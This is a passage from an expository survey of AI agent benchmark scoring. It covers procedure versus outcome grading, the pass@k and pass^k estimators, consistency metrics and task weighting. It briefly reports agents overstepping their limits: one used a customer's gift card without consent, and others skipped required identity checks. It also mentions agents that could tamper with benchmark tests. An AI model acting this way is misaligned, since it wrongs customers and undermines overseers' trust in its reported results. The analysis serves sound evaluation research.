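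Many of these violations were trivial. The instructions forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in 128 of its 140 episodes, which accounted for 449 of its 723 violations. In one episode, it correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings at a customer's request. AgentPex flagged it for commenting that her itinerary "now makes more sense" and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The second requirement came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task.

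o4-mini never combined a message with a tool call, but it skipped a required identity check seven times, which neither of the other two models did. A company that handles customers' money should worry more about those seven skipped checks than about Claude's 449 violations, even though o4-mini would score better on a simple count.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClawBench*, used a narrower definition. They collected 31,264 episodes in which OpenClaw agents, running on six models, attempted BFCL tasks, and 31,135 of these passed. A language model labelled an episode anomalous only if it found evidence of one of five problems, such as making a change before resolving an ambiguity or ignoring an error and taking a riskier step. It labelled 2,904 of the passing episodes (9.33%) anomalous.

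| Work | Tasks | What counts against a pass | Share of passes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | τ-bench, retail and airline | A breach of any of six conditions on actions and statements | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | τ²-bench, three businesses | Any departure from the extracted rules or the predicted plan | 83% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Liu and colleagues | BFCL tasks | One of five kinds of anomaly | 9.33% |

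The definitions cannot explain the whole spread, because the models and tasks also differ. But the number of rules alone has a large effect when a single breach counts as a violation for the whole episode. For the airline tasks, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's replies and 36 about the order of its actions. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking each of these 104 rules, 65% of its episodes would contain a violation.

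Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because several judges labelled the same episodes. In a set of 300, GPT-5.4 flagged 122 when its prompt contained only a brief instruction and 54 when it contained the full written definitions. The human annotators settled on 25. Adding the definitions more than halved the rate GPT-5.4 measured, even though the episodes were the same.

The human figure is also uncertain. The two annotators initially disagreed about whether 22 of the 300 episodes were anomalous. The model labeled as anomalous all 25 episodes in the annotators' final count, plus 20 that they considered normal. These labels came from a later round than the ones behind the 9.33%, so the check doesn't directly show how accurate that figure is.

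Lucky guesses are one source of disagreement. Suppose an agent has a search tool but correctly answers a question about a historical law from memory. Liu and colleagues count this as normal if the fact is stable and the task doesn't ask for verification, but they acknowledge that a stricter definition would make it an anomaly. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator has to choose one before comparing agents, because some models answer from memory more often than others.

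### Should a broken rule cancel a pass?

The case for grading procedure starts from the premise that some rules protect things the end state does not record, such as a customer's consent to a charge. Grading by results would catch the $209 upgrade if the database stored the price she agreed to, so that the grader could compare it with the price she paid. But somebody would have to anticipate every promise or fact that matters and create a field for it, whereas a transcript already contains what the customer heard.

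Some written rules protect nothing, and some are mistaken. Agents in τ²-bench must use a calculator tool, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did sums such as $248 + $259 in its reply and got them right. Sharma and colleagues ask whether this is a fault or a sensible way to save time. They suggest that instructions should distinguish binding rules from advice. This would help evaluators as well as agents, because ignoring advice should not cancel a pass when the result is right.

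A breach that is harmless in one episode may cause harm in another. In two of Cao and colleagues' airline episodes, customers asked Kimi to put a refund on a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and Kimi used a gift card without asking. Both episodes passed because the answer key named the same gift card. If the new flights had cost more than the old ones, Kimi would have, by doing the same thing, charged a card the customer had not agreed to use.

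An evaluator could often expose an agent's habit of skipping required steps by adding tasks instead of grading procedure. If every test customer is genuine, skipping the identity check never affects the result, but it will if one customer in ten is an impostor. Adding tasks works well for dangers that the evaluator can foresee and simulate. It works less well for rare dangers, which may take thousands of episodes to appear, whereas an evaluator who reads the log can see the skipped check every time.

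Procedure grading also assumes that the grader can recognize a breach. The fact that many routes are valid is a reason not to require an agent to match a recorded sequence of actions, but a grader can still apply a rule such as "get approval before charging the customer", which leaves the rest of the route open. Rezaeian and colleagues' check shows that a grader can examine every action without prescribing a route.

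Judges' errors are a more serious problem. A program can find the tool call left by an identity check, but deciding whether the agent described a policy fairly takes judgment. Anthropic recommends calibrating model judges against human experts, giving each criterion its own judge and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. This should reduce errors, but some will probably remain, given the 22 disagreements between Liu and colleagues' annotators. End-state graders make mistakes too, so the choice of grader for a given rule should depend on which mistakes are more common.

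Even a real breach doesn't necessarily justify turning a pass into a fail. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no conditions ignore severity, and they suggest weighting violations by risk. A simpler remedy is to let only a short list of serious breaches cancel a pass and to report the others separately. A shop's list might include unapproved charges, skipped identity checks and false statements about prices, but not subjective comments.

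### The case for grading results only

The best argument for ignoring procedure when scoring agents is that it is usually only a means to a result. A customer wants the right refund and doesn't care how many records the agent opened. If a procedure matters, agents that skip it should get worse results across a large and varied enough set of tasks. If they don't, the rule may be unnecessary, and grading agents on it would reward obedience without benefiting anyone.

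This argument becomes stronger as agents improve. The people who write procedures draw on the methods they know, and a capable agent may find better ones. A score that includes procedure could fall as the agent gets better, or push developers towards agents that follow a checklist even when doing so serves the customer worse. Results also tend to be easier to check and reproduce, since a program can compare two databases without interpreting a conversation.

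Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations calls checking for a specific sequence of steps "too rigid" and says it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, because a model may take an unexpected but correct path.

Neither guide rules out grading the steps an agent takes, though. Google recommends checking whether the chosen steps solved the problem "successfully and safely", and safety may depend on how the agent reached the result. Anthropic's sample grader for a refund requires an identity check, and its sample for a coding task requires the agent to run the tests. Anthropic presents both as illustrations of the available graders, not as a standard set.

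Anthropic's guide also describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a τ²-bench flight booking by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution. τ²-bench grades mainly by results, so the example counts at least as much against comparing results with a single prepared answer as against enforcing written rules. The airline might also disagree that the solution was better.

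The case for grading procedure seems stronger for rules that protect the customer directly, such as consent and honesty about prices. A customer who agreed to pay $69 is wronged as soon as the agent charges her $209, regardless of what the database records. Results are the better test for rules that are only a means to accuracy, such as using a calculator or looking up a booking again, unless an error would be very serious.

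Many rules fall between these two groups, and data could settle part of the dispute over them. A company could compare passing episodes that broke a given rule with passing episodes that didn't, matched by type of request, to see how often each kind later led to a complaint or a correction.

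## Scoring a task by repeated episodes

Scoring repeated episodes as a set makes the task the unit of analysis. The end state and log of one episode don't show what the agent would do if the same customer made the same request tomorrow. To find out, an evaluator has to restore the starting state and run the task again.

### Three scores from the same episodes

Suppose an agent passes a particular task with probability *p*, and no episode affects another. For that task,

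pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. The formulas hold only if the episodes are independent. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, warn that leftover files or cached data from one attempt can help or hinder the next, so every episode needs a fresh copy of the starting state.

Nobody knows *p*, so evaluators run *n* episodes of the task, count the *c* that pass, and look at every possible group of *k* episodes among the *n*. If C(n, k) is the number of such groups, the estimates are

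pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In the refund log, task C passed three of its five episodes, which form ten pairs. Both episodes passed in three pairs and both failed in one, so the task's estimated pass^2 is 30% and its estimated pass@2 is 90%. Tasks A and B score 100% on both measures, and task D scores zero. Averaged over the four tasks, pass^2 is 57.5%, pass@1 is 65% and pass@2 is 72.5%.

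According to Milletarì and Kundu, Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimator in 2021, in work on models that write code. That estimator and the one for pass^k are both *unbiased*, meaning their estimates would average out to the true value if someone repeated the experiment many times. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate of pass^k is the share of tasks that passed every time, which is 50% in the log.

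### Two agents that average 50%

One hypothetical agent always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task.

| Agent | pass^4 | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flipper | 6% | 50% | 94% |

A shop could use the specialist if it learned which requests to send to a person instead. That would not work with the coin-flipper, because it can fail on any type of request. But a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones would prefer the coin-flipper, which solves almost every task within four tries.

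Comparing totals from repeated runs of the whole benchmark would obscure the coin-flipper's inconsistency. On 500 tasks, its total would fall between about 46% and 54% in 95% of runs, because its luck on individual tasks largely averages out. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that an agent does the same thing each time on a given task.

### Raising the average to a power

Raising a published pass@1 to the power *k* gives pass^k only if the agent's odds of success are the same on every task. The calculation therefore works for the coin-flipper but not for the specialist.

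Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35

Squaring the average gives 0.12. The true pass^2 is the average of the squares:

0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19

The difference of about 0.07 equals the variance of the success rates across tasks, so the shortcut is right only if every task has the same rate. Its relative error grows with *k*. For two episodes, the true value is about 1.5 times the shortcut's. For eight, it is nearly 200 times as large (4.2% against 0.02%), because nearly all runs of eight straight successes come from the easier tasks. The same shortcut overestimates pass@k, giving 58% for two attempts when the true figure is 51%.

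The shortcut does give the chance that the agent serves several customers whose requests are chosen separately. For two customers, that chance is 0.35 × 0.35, or 12%. The 19% is the chance that it would serve one customer's request correctly twice. A manager should use the average to estimate how often the agent will get through a day of varied requests without a failure, provided the test's mix of tasks matches the shop's. Predicting whether a particular request will keep working requires pass^k.

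El Filali and Bedar blur this distinction. They take an agent with a 70% success rate on one flight-rebooking task and calculate a 34.3% chance that it handles three consecutive requests. That is correct if all three requests are the same task, or if each is drawn independently from a mix of tasks with an average success rate of 70%. But a benchmark with a pass@1 of 70% could have a pass^3 anywhere from 34.3% to 70%, depending on how much success rates vary across its tasks.

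### Eight passes in ten trials

The unbiased estimator can also mislead, especially for a single task. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that passes eight of ten trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure, so the estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. They interpret this as a 2.2% chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%.

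The estimator isn't broken. With ten trials it can only return one of four values:

| Passes in ten trials | Estimated pass^8 | Chance of this result if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 11% |
| 9 | 20% | 27% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 7 or fewer | 0% | 32% |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 17%, as it should be. But their standard deviation, or typical distance from that average, is 30 percentage points, so an evaluator with only this one task learns very little from the estimate.

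Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance shows why. For *n* episodes and groups of *k*, it adds up, over every possible number of shared episodes *r*,

(chance that two random groups share r episodes) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ)

Averaging over groups removes less noise when the groups share more episodes. Any two groups of eight drawn from ten episodes share at least six, so the 45 possible groups contain far less information than 45 independent groups would. With 100 episodes, the standard deviation would fall to about seven points.

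El Filali and Bedar define pass^k with the simpler formula (c/n)ᵏ. For eight passes in ten trials it gives 17%, which matches the true value in this example. But if the ten trials were repeated many times, the formula would average 29%, because getting nine or ten passes raises the estimate more than getting six or seven lowers it. Its estimates are about as noisy as those of the unbiased estimator.

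A single episode can change pass^8 substantially, as results from Agarwal and colleagues show. They ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each combination of task and customer type. When the task was to check whether a payment qualified for a refund, pass@1 ranged from 88% to 94% across customer types, and pass^8 ranged from 23% to 50%. The lower scores correspond to 14 passes out of 16, and the higher scores to 15.

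Averaging over hundreds of tasks makes the noise manageable, but the estimate for each task is still unreliable. A task with a true success rate of 95% has a 77% chance of passing all five of its episodes, so many tasks with perfect records will eventually fail.

### Ten runs of the same coding benchmark

Early agents already had low consistency. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports that τ-bench's original results included agents that passed 60% of episodes but were only 25% consistent over repeated trials. Those models are now obsolete, and later experiments measured this inconsistency more thoroughly.

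Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of 12 configurations, a total of 60,000 episodes. The configurations combined three models, two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The coding model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but a team that ran it once could have reported a score as low as 28.8% or as high as 32.4%.

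Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely word, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change the result. In one pair of runs on a task in the web framework Django, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

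Bjarnason and colleagues found that episodes typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, and they argue that these small differences grow into different strategies. The Django case makes this plausible, but early divergence alone is weak evidence for it, because two successful episodes will also differ in wording almost immediately. To show that an early difference decided the result, researchers would have to restart many episodes from just before and just after it and compare how often they pass.

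At the median level of noise, a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator would need nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 runs, and detecting a five-point improvement would take two. So a single run can often identify a much better agent, but not a slightly better one. These calculations apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks.

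The totals varied less than they would have if every task had the same odds. For DeepSWE-preview's average of 31.4%, equal odds would produce a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, but the actual figure was 1.0. Many tasks must have passed or failed nearly every time. The measures for groups of five runs show how much uncertainty remained on the others:

| Model and scaffold | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
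|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 is 37.4 points above its pass^5. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best and worst cases, but that figure is the largest rise from pass@1 to pass@5.

### ThinkingBox: 20 attempts at 507 tasks

ThinkingBox, a test from Microsoft, covers longer business procedures. Its 507 tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and support for the staff of a bank and a consulting firm. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent must find out the booking number and the guest's preference, add the request to the booking, and close the support ticket correctly. The grader compares the final database with a target, and for this task a language model also checks whether the agent warned the guest that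 the room depends on availability. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports results for 12 models with 20 attempts per task. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1, at 65.36%. It passed 91.12% of tasks at least once (pass@20) and 25.25% on all 20 attempts (pass^20). Estimating pass^20 by raising pass@1 to the 20th power would have given 0.02%, more than a thousand times too low.

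The same results are easier to interpret as numbers of tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 times | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70 | 285 | 152 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 16 | 411 | 80 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 are practically tied on pass@1. But Claude had more than four times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt, while Kimi solved 72 more tasks at least once. A company that lets an agent act without supervision would probably prefer Claude, and one that can check several attempts before using any of them might prefer Kimi.

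*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger round of tests with 18 models. Claude Opus 5 led with a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If the two rounds are comparable, it passed only about one percentage point more episodes than GPT-5.4 but had a perfect record on nearly twice as many tasks. Kimi-K3 scored 57.37% on pass@1 but only 17.60% on pass^20.

In the 12-model round, an average of 77.5% of each model's failed episodes contained a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not recover from. Perhaps the agents recovered from similar trouble in some episodes but not others, which would explain why they passed so many tasks only some of the time. Comparing passed and failed episodes of the same task could test this.

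The three measures can also show what kind of improvement an agent has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on ThinkingBox. Its pass@1 rose in all five areas, by 3.9 to 14.5 points, and its estimated pass^k also rose, but its pass@5 and pass@20 showed no statistically significant change. The training seems to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. The average also hides declines on individual tasks. Of the 104 bank-support tasks, 69 had a higher pass rate after training and 28 had a lower one, although some of these changes were within the noise.

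### Is an agent that always fails consistent?

Pass^k combines ability and consistency, since an agent can score badly because it cannot do the task or because it succeeds only sometimes. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure consistency separately. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded instructions, simulated software faults and changed the format of the tools' data.

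The overall reliability score averages three parts. Consistency measures whether repeated episodes have similar results, routes and costs. Robustness compares success under changed conditions with success under normal ones. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is reported separately.

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action in each run but performed them in a different order. Their confidence came to match their success rates more closely on average, but on GAIA they became no better at telling which tasks they would fail.

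Their measure of consistent results starts from the variance of a task's results, p(1 − p), which is greatest when *p* is one half. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With five episodes, a task receives one of these scores:

| Episodes passed (of 5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

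An agent that fails every episode of every task therefore gets the maximum consistency score. In the refund log, the agent's consistency is 0.76, and task D, which never passes, contributes as much to that score as task A, which always passes. If an engineer improves the agent so that it passes task D three times in five, its pass@1 rises from 65% to 80% and its pass^5 stays at 50%. No customer is worse off, but the agent's consistency falls to 0.52.

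One of the main findings of Rabanser and colleagues is that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the Princeton team's own summary, explains that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. That may be true, but a small model would also score as consistent if it failed all the hard tasks every time. Comparing two models only on tasks that both can solve at least occasionally would help separate these explanations.

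Rabanser and colleagues give reasons for separating reliability from ability. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep making harder tests. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in consistency, as the specialist and the coin-flipper do, and engineers can study and fix failures much more easily when the same tasks fail every time than when the failing tasks change from run to run.

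Consistency is most useful when someone can recognize in advance the tasks that an agent always fails. A shop can block split refunds, for example, if it knows the agent gets them wrong. If the failing requests look like any others, consistency is of little practical use unless the agent can predict its own failures, and on GAIA that ability had not noticeably improved.

Rabanser and colleagues also overstate their case when they describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. An agent that passes 90% of episodes cannot have a consistency score below 0.64, however its failures are spread, while one that passes 50% can score anywhere from 0 to 1. The score therefore distinguishes agents best when their accuracy is in the middle of the range, and less well as it approaches 100%.

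NIST's definition of reliability requires an item to "perform as required", and an agent that never issues a refund does not meet it. It is fair to call such an agent consistent, but few buyers would call it reliable. Rabanser and colleagues present their definition as a working one for measurement, so the disagreement is partly about labels. It still matters for their overall score, in which an agent can get credit for failing consistently.

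They themselves raise a further objection, that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who uses an agent for brainstorming wants different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles. They answer that users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose. This seems right for ideas and routes, but it is hard to see how a customer benefits when the same valid refund request succeeds only sometimes.

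For most readers, counts of the tasks an agent always passes, sometimes passes and never passes would be clearer than a single consistency score. The counts distinguish an agent that always passes some tasks and never passes others from one that passes each task only some of the time, and they don't give an agent credit for failing consistently. They depend on the number of episodes, so every agent in a comparison should have the same number.

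### When is it still the same task?

So far, a task has meant a fixed goal and starting state. Real customers also differ in their wording and history, and some use the system just after its tools have changed. An evaluator has to decide which of these differences to hold constant.

Gupta tested changes in wording on 20 office and shopping tasks, with two attempts under each set of conditions. The success rate with Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, fell from 96.9% to 88.1% after a program rewrote the instructions. That is 14 more failures in 160 episodes. The program could also add irrelevant details or have the user correct a mistake halfway through, which arguably makes the task harder instead of merely wording it differently.

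Rabanser and colleagues used five paraphrases of each instruction and divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the rate on the originals. Scores on this measure varied widely between models, but most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or returned data in another format. A ratio of averages can miss changes in individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to pass and pass ten that it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Tool changes can also hurt performance despite the high scores in this study. In the QuoteBench experiment, an undisclosed change in how commands reached the shell cut success by at least 55 points.

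An agent's score can also depend on the user. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, filled ten phone apps with content to match the interests of ten invented users, then gave six agents 120 kinds of task for each user. The agents passed 50.0% of the tasks on average, but each passed only 16.7% to 25.8% of the 120 kinds for all ten users. Training one agent on demonstrations raised its average from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered the share of kinds it passed for all ten users from 22.5% to 20.0%. Whether the training looks like progress therefore depends on the unit, although the drop is only three kinds of task.

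Differences between users only partly explain these low shares. In half of the tasks, the target was an item from the user's own content, so different users were asking for different things. Chance also contributes, because an agent that passes a task 90% of the time for every user would still fail at least one of ten users about 65% of the time. The success rates of the best- and worst-served users differed by 6.9 percentage points when the instruction and target were identical for everyone, and chance alone could plausibly produce that gap with about 360 episodes per user. Running every task several times for each user would separate the two effects.

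In conversations, the simulated customer also adds variation. A language model plays the customer in both τ-bench and ThinkingBox, so two episodes can differ because the customer answered a question differently. The measured consistency therefore reflects both the agent and the simulator. When Agarwal and colleagues varied the customer's personality in single episodes of one payment task, the agent finished in three steps with an impatient customer but used all 15 allowed steps with an anxious one who kept asking for clarification. However, over 16 repeats judged by the final state, the agent completed that task every time for every personality.

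The best design is to vary these factors and repeat each version several times. Suppose an agent passes all five episodes when a customer writes "refund" and fails all five when she writes "money back". Pooling the ten episodes gives 50%, the same score as an agent that passes or fails at random. Scoring the wordings separately shows that the agent is consistent on each one and has trouble with a single phrase, which an engineer can fix. To estimate how the agent will perform with real customers, a company should then weight each wording's pass rate by how often customers use it.

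### When one success is enough

El Filali and Bedar recommend pass@k for work such as writing code or generating ideas, where an agent can produce several versions and a person picks the best. Pass@k suits this work because failed attempts do little harm and the person can recognize a good version.

A refund usually meets neither condition. ThinkingBox restores the database before every attempt, but a shop cannot take back money that its agent has sent to the wrong person. Pass@k counts a task as solved even if the agent made four damaging attempts before the good one. It is a fair measure for actions like refunds only if the agent makes its attempts on a copy of the records and the shop applies only the one that passes its checks.

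The quality of those checks limits the benefit of trying again. Suppose an agent is right 30% of the time and makes up to five attempts, so its pass@5 is 83%. A checker accepts every correct attempt but also one in ten wrong ones. If the company uses the first accepted attempt, it gets a correct result 73% of the time and a wrong one 17% of the time. If the company can't tell correct attempts from wrong ones, its success rate stays at 30% even with five attempts.

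Pass@k is also useful during development, because a high pass@k with a low pass@1 means the agent can find a solution but rarely does. Training might make those solutions more frequent, as it appears to have done for Qwen3.8-27B. But Milletarì and Kundu caution that pass@k does not predict what an agent will achieve after training or set an upper bound on it.

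## Averaging across tasks: weights, groups and margins of error

A benchmark score is an average, and every average gives each item in it some weight. If item *i* has score sᵢ and weight wᵢ, then

average = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_N s_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

A plain average sets every weight to 1. Someone still has to decide whether the items are actions, episodes, tasks or something else.

### Six weightings of ten episodes

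Suppose an agent completes ten episodes for a shop. Nine are order lookups of five actions each, all correct. In the tenth, the agent reconciles a month of payments in 100 actions and gets half of them wrong. Pooling the actions gives 95 correct out of 145, or 66%. Averaging the accuracy of each episode gives (9 × 100% + 50%) / 10, or 95%.

To use other weights, we need a few more facts. Suppose the nine lookups are three attempts at each of three tasks, all from one family of similar tasks. A person would need four minutes for each lookup and four hours for the reconciliation. The shop values each lookup at $5 and the reconciliation at $500.

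| Equal weight for each | Share of the weight on the reconciliation | Average step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 10% | 95% |
| Task | 25% | 88% |
| Task family | 50% | 75% |
| Action | 69% | 66% |
| Hour of human work | 87% | 57% |
| Dollar of value | 92% | 54% |

The gap is even wider under pass/fail scoring, with the reconciliation counted as a fail. The score is 90% when each episode has equal weight and 8% when each dollar has equal weight.

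Episode weights suit a business whose requests arrive in the same proportions as in the log. Dollar weights suit one that wants to know how much of the value the agent delivers. Task weights prevent the score from changing just because an evaluator repeated some tasks more often than others. Action weights are the hardest to defend, because they depend on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent had given up on the reconciliation after 20 actions, ten of them wrong, its pooled accuracy would have been 85%.

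Evaluators can compromise between weighting every task equally and weighting every task family equally. METR's 228 software tasks belong to 79 families, and Nguyen and Fithian follow METR in giving each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task. It would count 16 times as much with equal task weights and the same with equal family weights. Evaluators can't use statistics to decide which weighting is right, because the weights define the population of tasks that the score describes.

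### How the better agent can have the lower average

Suppose a shop sends most of its complex requests to agent A and most of its simple ones to agent B.

| Requests | Passed by A | Passed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Complex | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

Agent A is better at both kinds of request but trails by more than 22 points overall, because nine in ten of its requests were complex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Giving both agents the same weights fixes this. With half the weight on each kind of request, A scores 77.5% and B 70%, and A would also lead under any other shared weights.

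If two agents attempt every task in a benchmark equally often, Simpson's paradox can't affect their pass rates. It can still affect pooled step accuracy, because the agents can take different numbers of actions on the same task. Suppose A gets 98 of 100 actions right on an easy task and 240 of 300 on a hard one, while B gets 97 of 100 and 75 of 100. A is more accurate on both tasks, but its pooled accuracy is 84.5% and B's is 86%.

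Leaderboards with gaps in their data carry the same risk. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined 44 public submissions to τ²-bench, of which 34 included retail results and only 18 included banking results. Averaging only the domains each submission covered would favor submissions that left out the harder domain.

### Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified is Django

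SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 coding tasks from 12 Python projects. *SWE-ABS* (2026) counts 231 tasks (46%) from the web framework Django, two from the charting library seaborn and one from Flask, another web framework. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that the five largest projects supply more than 80% of the tasks. The original SWE-bench was less lopsided. According to Epoch AI, Django supplied 850 of its 2,294 tasks (37%).

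An agent that improves by ten points on Django alone therefore gains 4.6 points on the benchmark. An agent that goes from solving none of the tasks in the three smallest projects to solving all of them gains 2.2 points.

This mix would suit a company that mostly maintains Django, but people usually read the score as a measure of general coding ability. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 22.96% of 216 newer tasks from the original projects and 18.89% of 1,103 tasks from projects that SWE-bench had not used, even though those projects were generally smaller and simpler. The difference could be because developers have tuned agents to the original projects, but it could also be chance, since the four-point gap has a margin of error of about six points.

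Huang recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with equal weight for each project. Across 134 submissions, scores moved by up to 12 points. Two submissions had tied for first place at 79.2%. One of them, Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Opus, fell to 76.8%. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code took the lead, although its score also fell, from 78.8% to 78.0%.

The change of leader means little, because equal project weights make the score very noisy. The single Flask task now carries a twelfth of the total weight, as much as all 231 Django tasks together. Passing or failing it moves the score by 8.3 points, while the new leader is ahead by only 1.2. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the original top ten, using a 95% interval for each pair and requiring a lead of at least two points, and found no clear winner in 39. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences could be distinguished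 from zero.

Weighting projects equally also assumes that the differences that matter between tasks are differences between projects. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested this by writing new tasks from Django itself, such as filling in a missing method or repairing a corrupted one. Other teams' training for SWE-bench had improved their models little or not at all on these tasks. The test used no scaffold, so it could not detect improvements in searching a codebase or using tools. Still, the results suggest that the mix of task types in a benchmark can matter as much as the mix of projects.

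Evaluators have changed the task set as well as the weights. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks.

### Weighting by what clients paid

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, weights tasks by their price. It contains more than 1,400 freelance software jobs from Upwork, for which clients paid over $1 million in total. The most expensive engineering job was worth $32,000, so it counts about 45 times as much as the average job in the dollar score, but the same as any other job in a pass rate.

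*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent research, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the engineering tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks, which involve choosing the best of several technical proposals. It earned about $403,000, or roughly 40% of the money available. These figures don't show whether the higher-paying jobs were harder, because an average with equal weight per task would also lie between 26.2% and 44.9%. To tell, a reader would need the pass rate and the earnings for each kind of work.

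The results are now of historical interest, since the model is obsolete and agents could tamper with the original tests. Weighting by price remains useful, but a price reflects what success is worth to a client, and failure can cost far more. For example, a $50 fix could break a shop's payment page.

### Weights hidden in a formula

Some scoring formulas contain weights that nobody stated. SWE-fficiency asks agents to make existing programs run faster. For each of its 498 tasks, it divides the agent's speedup by a human expert's, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent matched the expert. It then combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

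score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

The scoring script raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator, while a task at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and hit the minimum on one would therefore score 0.33 instead of 1.

A patch that fails its tests is scored as if the agent had left the program unchanged. If the expert had made that program 500 times faster, the agent's ratio is 1/500, and the task gets 500 times the weight of a task where the agent matched the expert. The tasks with the largest expert speedups can therefore get the most weight, even if the agent did no damage.

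Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, calculated these hidden weights for eight submissions. Each submission's worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of its total weight. Chen and colleagues then raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, so that no task could count more than twice as much as a matched one. Six of the eight ranks changed:

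| Model | Official rank | Rank with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5 |
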